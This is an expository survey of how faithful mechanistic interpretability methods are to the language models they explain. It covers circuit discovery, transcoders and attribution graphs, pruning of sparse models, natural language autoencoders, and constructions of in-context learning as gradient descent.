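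These results show that each circuit can do the task alone, but not that the model uses them as separate routes. Removal is a better test of that. In network C, switching off the two neurons for Algorithm A leaves Algorithm B working, and the network still computes XOR. When Chen and colleagues removed their first circuit and kept everything else, including nearly all of the second, accuracy fell to 46%, about what one would get by guessing between two names. Removing the second circuit had almost the same effect. So neither was a working spare for the other inside the model. (The search may have favoured this outcome, because it also rewarded circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour.)

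A much smaller circuit performs the task in a way that the whole model probably does not. Its three connections run from the input through the first neuron layer and head 7 of layer 10 to the output, and it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. That head is one of the two that lower the scores of names. The circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every word and lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's, which would favour the right name. In the whole model, the same head normally works against the right name. If this reading is correct, the circuit is a how-possibly mechanism built from the model's own weights.

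The paper's theory supports a similar conclusion. A model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, and so many subsets of these connections exist that different ones must add up to nearly the same total. As long as the right answer leads by some margin, all of these subsets produce it. Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove, under assumptions they consider mild, that a task has several circuits with little overlap. The proof is about what subsets can do on their own, so it would hold however the complete model used its connections.

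### Different tests, different circuits

Some disagreements disappear once researchers specify what they mean by a circuit. Wang's team had scored the original IOI circuit by how much of the model's preference for the right name it recovered:

score = 100% × (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model)

They replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and obtained a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details of this procedure, for example by replacing single connections instead of whole components, or by using activations from another prompt instead of averages. Depending on such choices, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%.

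The choice of replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of from training. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. A test that sets this connection to 0 destroys the information, so it counts the connection as part of the circuit. A test that substitutes activations from another input leaves the information intact, so it does not count the connection. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three found the right circuit once the researchers judged them by the same kind of replacement that the algorithms used.

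In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, setting connections to 0 tests the whole process, including how the model comes to output a name at all. Using average activations instead leaves that step in place and tests only how the model selects between the names. The two resulting circuits do not conflict, because they explain different behaviours.

Circuits also had less room to differ when they had to match more of the model's behaviour. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits to match the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, and the least similar pair had an overlap of 34%. When they required only the right choice between the two names, the lowest overlap fell to 6%.

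### Chance in the choice of inputs

To find a circuit, researchers usually measure how much each connection matters on a sample of prompts and average the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examined how much these estimates depend on the sample. Even exact measurements of a connection's effect in GPT-2 Small varied widely from prompt to prompt, and a popular fast approximation varied more. When they redrew the sample at random, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap between one circuit and a typical one even further, to as low as 7% and 9%. They note that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since better estimates or more data might remove some of the instability.

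In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) removed some of the variation between circuits found from different samples. A standard approximation tracks a connection's activation as the input changes gradually from one prompt to another, and gives every step equal weight. They instead weighted each step by how much the activation changed during it. Circuits from different samples were then at least as similar as before, and often more similar.

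Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the IOI circuit appeared to recover tens of thousands of percent of the model's preference. Wu and colleagues later explained these results by showing that extreme values of a similar score usually come from dividing by a preference close to zero, even where the circuit and the model differ little.

They also found a systematic difference between circuits. GPT-2 Small can choose between singular and plural verbs in several sentence patterns, and these patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups barely overlapped. Averaging over all the sentences may therefore mix two mechanisms, each the actual one for its own inputs. Wu's team infers that the model uses redundant algorithms, but the overlap figures don't establish this, because different connections can carry out the same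 algorithm.

One check is to test a circuit on inputs other than those it came from. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with five Pythia models on a task that required continuing sequences like "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, only about a quarter of the connections recurred in all three searches on words of the same frequency, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range, such as rare words, improved performance on other words 81 to 97% as much as on words in that range.

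The team also checked that its method could detect a real difference. It trained small models either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first symbol. Removing components confirmed that these two rules relied on different parts of the network. In these models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This is good evidence that most of the variety in the copying circuits comes from the search. It does not show that the models have several independent routes, and Bayat Makou and colleagues say that showing this would require removing multiple circuits. When they removed a single circuit, accuracy fell to almost 0, which suggests that no complete backup circuit remained.

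### Would two auditors report the same mechanism?

Conflicting circuit explanations of the same model could have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation covering their general logic. It also gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in those decisions. Mahale regards mechanistic interpretability as the obvious source of evidence for such documents, and wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements about the same model.

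For *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale searched GPT-2 Small for IOI circuits while varying seven choices:

- the objective of the search
- the kind of value substituted for a removed connection
- the altered prompts used as a contrast
- the score used to evaluate circuits
- the threshold that determines circuit size
- the version of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations of these options, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components.

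The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median overlap between circuits was 4%. The most common statement, supported by 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour comes from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, supported by 28%, was that it comes from a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, with 80% as the most lenient threshold. Support reached only 73% even for the vaguest version of the statements.

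Much of the conflict comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and a circuit of 10,000 will involve many components whatever the mechanism is. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still conflicted about where in the model the behaviour is located. With the original statements, 27.5% of pairs of circuits conflicted, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections of equal size. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same conclusion. The study covers only one model and one task, so the rates could be quite different for others.

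Mahale denies that these circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as the copying circuits seemed to be. After adjusting for overall accuracy, the prompts one circuit got right were almost no help in predicting which ones another would get right. But accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is barely better than chance when choosing between two names. The copying circuits, apart from a few in the smallest model, kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits that do a task well may therefore have more in common than Mahale's figures suggest, although even the accurate IOI circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts.

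Mahale's rule would make it harder for a provider to file whichever circuit suited it best. However, the rule measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something false. If they had all tested Yavuz's capital-city neurons by setting them to 0, they could have agreed that the neurons recall capitals. The rule could also block a true statement. If a model had two routes, and half the analysts found one while half found the other, neither route would reach 80%, and a correct filing would have to describe both.

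## If a readable substitute gives the same outputs, does it explain the original model?

The circuits in Mahale's study link attention heads and whole neuron layers, so even a correct circuit reveals little about what any layer computes. Individual neurons would give more detail, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for circuits in a more readable imitation of the model, called a replacement model, which may reach the same outputs as the original in a different way.

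### From transcoders to attribution graphs

The usual building block is the transcoder, which imitates one neuron layer. It receives the layer's input *x* and learns to predict the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this design:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

prediction = *Dz* + *c*

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each number in *z* is the activation of one unit, called a feature. A feature's row in *E* determines which inputs activate it, and its column in *D* is what it adds to the output when it is active. A transcoder usually has far more features than the layer has inputs, but training keeps most of them at 0 for any given input by minimising

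‖layer's output − prediction‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first term measures the error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Features that are rarely active tend to be easier to interpret. For example, one feature in GPT-2 Small responds mainly to fragments of Polish surnames.

Connections between features are also simple. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number calculated from the transcoders' weights. Tracing the same influence through the original neurons would mean accounting for many non-linear functions. But the training objective rewards only sparsity and matching the layer's output, so the features need not correspond to anything inside the layer.

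Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs based on a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and every later one. If *a*ₖ stands for the activations of the features at layer *k*, the prediction for layer *m* is

*ŷ*ₘ = *D*₁→ₘ*a*₁ + *D*₂→ₘ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₘ→ₘ*a*ₘ

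This lets one feature stand for a concept that several layers in a row would otherwise represent again and again.

Replacing all the neuron layers with these predictions gives a complete replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original 50% of the time, in a test that excluded cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction at each layer for whatever the features failed to predict. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each position, and its factors for rescaling the activations. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's outputs on that prompt, but this match is no evidence about the mechanism, because the corrections guarantee it whatever the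 features are.

An attribution graph shows how the corrected model gets from the prompt to the output. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers typically keep only the most influential tenth of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

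The graph directly describes the replacement model, and it explains the original only with further evidence. It also omits how the attention patterns arise. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the output "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this step.

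### Checking the substitute against the original

The best-known attribution graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports both routes in the graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a more direct path runs from Dallas to "Austin".

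The researchers then tested the two-step route in Claude itself by adding or subtracting the features' contributions to its activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. In another test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

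The original model produced "Sacramento", so the replacement model's training did not guarantee that output. Swapping the Texas features for California features would be unlikely to produce California's capital if the Texas features had nothing to do with the state in Claude's own computation. The result is good evidence that Claude can use information about a state to choose a capital. However, the features belong to the transcoder. As in the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, being able to control the output through a direction does not quite show that the model normally uses that direction.

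Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the neuron layers up to a chosen point at values calculated from the transcoder, so direct effects on other features before that point must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. They also chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

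Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically by switching off one feature at a time and measuring the effect on later features. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed completely. The researchers also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. The graphs are thus more reliable for single steps than for long chains, which is a problem because researchers use them largely to find chains.

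### A substitute that memorises

A transcoder can predict a layer's outputs accurately and still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example small enough to inspect. The original layer takes a list of numbers and replaces each with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

For *x* = −0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Transcoders that Olah trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons.

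Olah then made one particular list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), come up repeatedly, in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed a feature that responded specifically to *p* and produced *p* as its output:

contribution to the output = *p* × ReLU(λ(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − *b*)

(This λ is a weight, not the sparsity setting.) The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they did not activate on *p*. The original layer processes *p* like any other list, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original had not.

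This happens because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features. The original's method needs three for *p*, one for each 1 in the list, while memorising *p* needs only one. Whether memorising features appeared depended on how often *p* recurred multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Language models also train on text with many repeated passages, such as software licences, and may memorise some of them. A memorising feature in a transcoder could therefore be either accurate or an artefact.

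One can expose the false feature by changing the input slightly. Suppose λ = 1, *b* = 2 and no other feature is active. At *p*, the first three outputs are all 1, as they should be. If the first input drops to 0.9, all three outputs drop to 0.9, whereas in the original only the first one does. The Jacobian is the table of all such sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three numbers at *p*, the two Jacobians are:

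| | Original: *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Memorising feature: *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training objective. Here the sum is 6. Calculating full tables for a large layer would take too much computation, so Olah multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. The penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

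Jacobian matching in effect tests very small interventions on a layer's input, so it checks whether outputs match near the training examples as well as on them. A transcoder can still partly match the Jacobian without computing outputs the way the model does. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it can have a large effect on the Jacobian. It is also unclear whether a perfect match is desirable. Models seem to spread one concept over several neurons that also help to represent other concepts, which is called superposition. Olah expects this sharing to add many small sensitivities to the Jacobian as by-products, which a good explanation should leave out. The note presents these points as preliminary.

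### What trained transcoders have in common with the original

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the Jacobian test to transcoders for real language models. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that had copied a single neuron. Those features alone also scored about 0.3, and the rest alone scored about 0.05.

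The features that did not copy neurons also tended to change when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Two transcoders with about a million features each shared only about 22,000, and about half of those were copies of neurons. Superposition might account for part of the low Jacobian score, but it does not explain why two transcoders for the same layer contain mostly different features. If each feature were a real part of the layer's computation, we would expect more of them to recur.

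Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the original's most active neurons, with a small learned correction. Its final predictions were closer to the original's than the transcoder version's were, even though it reconstructed each layer's output less accurately. So some of what transcoders capture improves the reconstruction but has little effect on what the model does. But transcoders also had features for many specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out. It is unclear whether the original model represents those phrases similarly.

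Results are more encouraging for a model whose true parts researchers know in advance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which the output of each neuron layer is by design a sum of a few known vectors. Transcoders recovered these vectors with an average similarity 52.6% higher than that of sparse autoencoders, which are similar tools that break down a layer's output without using its input. Learning how a layer turns inputs into outputs therefore seems to bring a substitute closer to the real parts. But this model already has the sparse structure that transcoders assume, so the task is easier than it would be for an ordinary model.

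### Two steps become one

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the original model, because it has to match the model's state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after each step are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match every layer's output, but it doesn't have to compute a later layer's output from an earlier one's.

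*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows what can go wrong. The researchers built a small network by hand to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), with each input either 1 or −1. Its first layer computes

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1) and *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1) and *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

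and its second layer computes

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1, and if *c* and *d* differ, one of *g* and *h* is 1. The second layer's sum is 2 only if both pairs differ, so *i* is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but no feature in its second layer was ever active. Features in its first layer wrote the value of *i* directly, replacing a two-step computation with a lookup table. Four of these features were each active for a different one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. For example, the feature ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) would give 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered both steps.

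Intervening on *e* distinguishes the original from the lookup version. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the original's first layer gives *e* = 1 and *g* = 1. If we set *e* to 0 before the second layer runs, the sum falls to 1 and *i* becomes 0. In the lookup version, *i* stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on *e*. The lookup table is a how-possibly explanation of the network, and it agrees with every output it was trained on, including those of the intermediate layer.

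The training objective favours the lookup because both methods reconstruct the outputs perfectly and the lookup has a lower penalty. Copying the original's method for this input takes three active features, for *e*, *g* and *i*, while the lookup needs only one, which writes to all three places. If the penalty counts active features, it is 3 for the original's method and 1 for the lookup. Anthropic's penalty also depends on how much each feature writes, measured as the length of a single vector that combines its writes to all layers. Three features that each write a 1 have a total length of 3, while one feature that writes three 1s has a length of √3, or about 1.7.

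One objection is that lookup tables do not scale. Four inputs have only 16 combinations, but a language model receives endlessly varied text, so a transcoder might have to learn the real intermediate steps. The researchers looked for signs of the same shortcut in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, often more than three times as many features were active in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders showed no such imbalance. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers accounted for nearly all contributions to the model's top prediction, while ordinary transcoders spread the contributions fairly evenly across layers.

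One would expect this if cross-layer transcoders skip intermediate steps, but also, roughly, if they do their intended job of merging repeated features into one early feature. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen the difficulty in a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart. Ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it omits an interaction found in the longer one, where the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature and the two groups then reinforced each other.

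Different substitutes can give different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard text for free software, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the graph from ordinary transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words related to selling. In the cross-layer graph, the prediction comes almost directly from the individual words of the licence, as if the model relied on memorisation alone. The verb features seem to be more than an artefact, since they were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". Still, nobody knows the true mechanism. The model may rely mostly on memorisation, with the ordinary transcoders adding unnecessary steps.

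### Training substitutes to share intermediate steps

The simplest remedy would be to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that skipping a layer would no longer reduce the penalty. In a brief informal trial with Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to the distribution of active features. Another option is to let a feature write only to the next few layers. That would rule out long shortcuts but could still allow short ones such as the XOR lookup, which skips only one layer.

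*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a training method that runs the substitute up to some layer, passes its activations to the remaining layers of the original, and penalises any difference in the final output. It also does the reverse. This pushes the substitute to produce intermediate states that the original can use, and to continue from the original's states. Passing the original's values of *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* to the second layer of the XOR lookup would expose the shortcut, because that layer has no active features for computing *i*.

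*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares three ways of testing transcoders. In the first, each layer's substitute receives the original model's activations. In the second, it receives activations that already contain errors from earlier substitutes. In the third, only one layer is replaced at a time. A substitute that exactly copied each layer's computation would do about equally well in all three tests. Similar results across tests don't show that a substitute copies the computation, however. The XOR lookup would do equally well in the first two because it makes no errors on the 16 inputs.

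The same paper also favours breaking down the model's own weights into simpler components over training new features to imitate its activations. The decomposition gave a better balance between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders trained on one layer at a time. Part of the advantage may come from training on the model's final output, so the researchers also trained transcoders that way for comparison. The components must add up to something close to the real network, which rules out one kind of error but does not by itself guarantee that they are the right units for an explanation.

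### Circuits pruned from sparse models

Gao and colleagues (2025) didn't need to build an imitation, because they trained transformers that are easier to read from the start. Almost all of the weights in these models are 0. To explain how a model does a narrow task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance on the task high. The circuits that remain are small and look interpretable. Every part of a pruned circuit comes from the original model, but the circuit is still a substitute because it runs without the parts they removed.

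A later replication confirmed that sparse models usually yield smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but it also found several signs that the circuits misrepresent the models. In one test, the model had to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". When these answers were replaced with nonsensical ones, "is" for men and "when" for women, pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. So pruning can assemble a behaviour from a model's parts even if the behaviour makes no sense.

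Some nodes also behaved differently after pruning. In one circuit, a node indicated whether the first person mentioned was male or female, and the circuit used it to choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, the same node's activation at that point did not depend on the first person mentioned. In another circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit did not need this pattern because it used only components that respond almost exclusively to names.

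The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is the first person's pronoun. Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female. A circuit can get these right either by choosing the first person's pronoun or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the wrong rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the performance target, but many of those produced circuits that scored close to 0 on same-gender sentences. These circuits differ from the model in behaviour as well as mechanism, and using them to predict its answers on new sentences would have given badly wrong results.

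One reason may be that pruning removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two parts outside the circuit add 5 and −5 to the score for the right answer. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant even though each affects the score. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can find many sets that happen to cancel. Researchers who break down models' weights have responded by proposing to remove random subsets of the outside parts instead, or to have an adversary choose the subsets that do the most damage. In the example, removing only one of the two parts would reveal that the circuit is incomplete. This resembles Hadad and colleagues' requirement that a circuit work for every set of values the missing parts could take. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in the network to break even a correct circuit. One solution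 is to make it choose a single set of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

These problems count against the pruning method rather than against sparse models, which may still be easier to explain if researchers find a better way to extract circuits. Transformers rescale their activations before some steps, which can amplify a weak signal that survives pruning. One partial repair, fixing the scale at the full model's values, improved results on the two-person sentences in one model and worsened them in another.

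### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder replaces features with English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models, each based on a copy of the model they wanted to study. The verbalizer receives an activation from the residual stream and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for a small difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

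score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

The reported scores reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means perfect recovery. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, which makes it impossible to check a description's accuracy directly.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing its role. In their example, a description lists the apologetic words that trigger an activation, such as "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score, and replacing it with a false claim would change the score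 only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction. In the Dallas case, by contrast, researchers changed the state and observed the effect, so a wrong account of its role could have failed the test.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports the objection. Before the main training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor normally learn from descriptions that Claude writes after reading the text. The researchers instead asked Claude for false descriptions. After the main training, this autoencoder scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. About 92% of the normal one's claims were also implausible.

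In its false descriptions, Claude still nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that seems to carry much of the information. An autoencoder trained only on the part of the description about the last word scored 0.67. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well, since a small true part can identify the activation while the rest goes unchecked. But the experiment used one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and could only measure whether claims were true of the text, not whether they were true of the model's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were more often right, especially about general themes.

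Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a high score as proof that an explanation is correct. They state that nothing in the training objective requires a description to be meaningful. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the last word of the next line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, the next line ended with a word from the new rhyme, such as "mouse", about half the time. In another case, the descriptions helped them find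 faulty training data that had made an early version of the model answer English questions in other languages.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show a causal connection and want to make them routine. They suggest separating the words that identify an activation from the claims about its role, then editing each claim to see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score gives the claim no support. If it changes, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and observe whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

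Even when a model's descriptions pass a test, the role of the state they describe can remain uncertain. The descriptions mention Claude's suspicion of being tested more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the test prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect this kind of unspoken suspicion. But a state that only registers artificial-sounding prompts would produce the same pattern, and no intervention has yet distinguished it from a belief about being tested.

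## Does proving that a network could run an algorithm explain what it learned?

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and choose weights by hand so that a network runs it, as in networks A and B. This proves that the network could run the algorithm, but not that training would produce those weights.

The best-known constructions concern in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given a dozen sentences with complaints labelled "bar" and compliments labelled "foo", a model can label a new complaint "bar" without any change to its weights. Ordinary training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent, which calculates how the error depends on each weight and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. In 2022 researchers began to propose that a transformer learns from its prompt by running gradient descent internally, on a small model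 represented in its activations.

### An attention layer that learns from examples

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and a correct answer *y*ᵢ, followed by a query *x*_q. A linear model with weights *W* has the error

*L*(*W*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

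One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σ (*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

If *W* starts at zero, the prediction for the query after one step is

(η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*_q)

An attention head can compute this sum. It compares the query with a "key" at each position and adds up the positions' "values", each in proportion to how well its key matches. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that make each input a key and each answer a value (with a change of sign that a later step reverses). They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that standard attention uses to turn the matches into proportions that add up to 1.

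With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.1 and the query 3, the matches are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Weighting the answers by these matches gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.1/2 gives 1.5. Gradient descent gets the same result by finding the weight 0.5 and multiplying it by 3. The examples follow the rule *y* = 2*x*, so the right answer is 6, and one step gets a quarter of the way there.

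Each further layer takes another step. The first layer also subtracts the new weight's prediction from each example's answer, which turns 2 and 4 into 1.5 and 3. The second layer applies the same formula to these remainders and adds 1.125, for a total of 2.625.

Attention normally computes the matches before it combines the values, so the weight 0.5 doesn't have to appear anywhere in the layer. "One step of gradient descent" and "a sum of the answers, weighted by similarity to the query" describe the same formula. Gradient descent requires more than a similarity-weighted sum only when it takes a second step, which uses the remainders.

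### What small trained transformers do

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on thousands of random linear tasks. Its predictions were almost the same as the constructed layer's. Because different algorithms could produce this agreement, they also compared the weights. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets performed as well as either. Both layers also became less accurate in the same way when inputs were larger than in training.

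For this one layer, the construction is a how-actually explanation. A later paper, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), suggests why training found it. It proves that one layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), results of this kind assume Gaussian inputs.

The evidence is weaker for deeper models. Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer transformer, they had to fit ten numbers to get a close match. They could also no longer average the trained and constructed weights without losing performance, even after the simple correction for scale. They expected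 their account to explain only part of in-context learning, and said it might describe just one of many methods.

### Newton's method and Bayesian averaging

One rival appeared the following year. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that trained transformers behave more like Newton's method. In the example above, the exact weight is Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*x*ᵢ² = 10/5 = 2. Newton's method approximates the division by repeatedly improving an estimate *M* of 1/5:

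new *M* = 2*M* − 5*M*²

Starting from *M* = 0.1, its predictions for the query 3 approach 6 much faster than those of gradient descent:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 5.98 |

A learning rate of 0.4 would let gradient descent solve this example in one step. But when each input is a list of numbers, a single rate has to work for all of them. Fu and colleagues generated inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. On these inputs, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps and Newton's method needed 21. A 12-layer transformer did about as well as Newton's method.

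They concluded that 12 layers could not be carrying out 2,000 gradient steps. This is a good argument against one step per layer, but it also counts against their own construction, which needs *k* + 8 layers to run *k* Newton steps, or 29 layers for 21 steps. The trained model's middle layers each made about three steps' worth of progress, so the model cannot be using the hand-built version of either algorithm.

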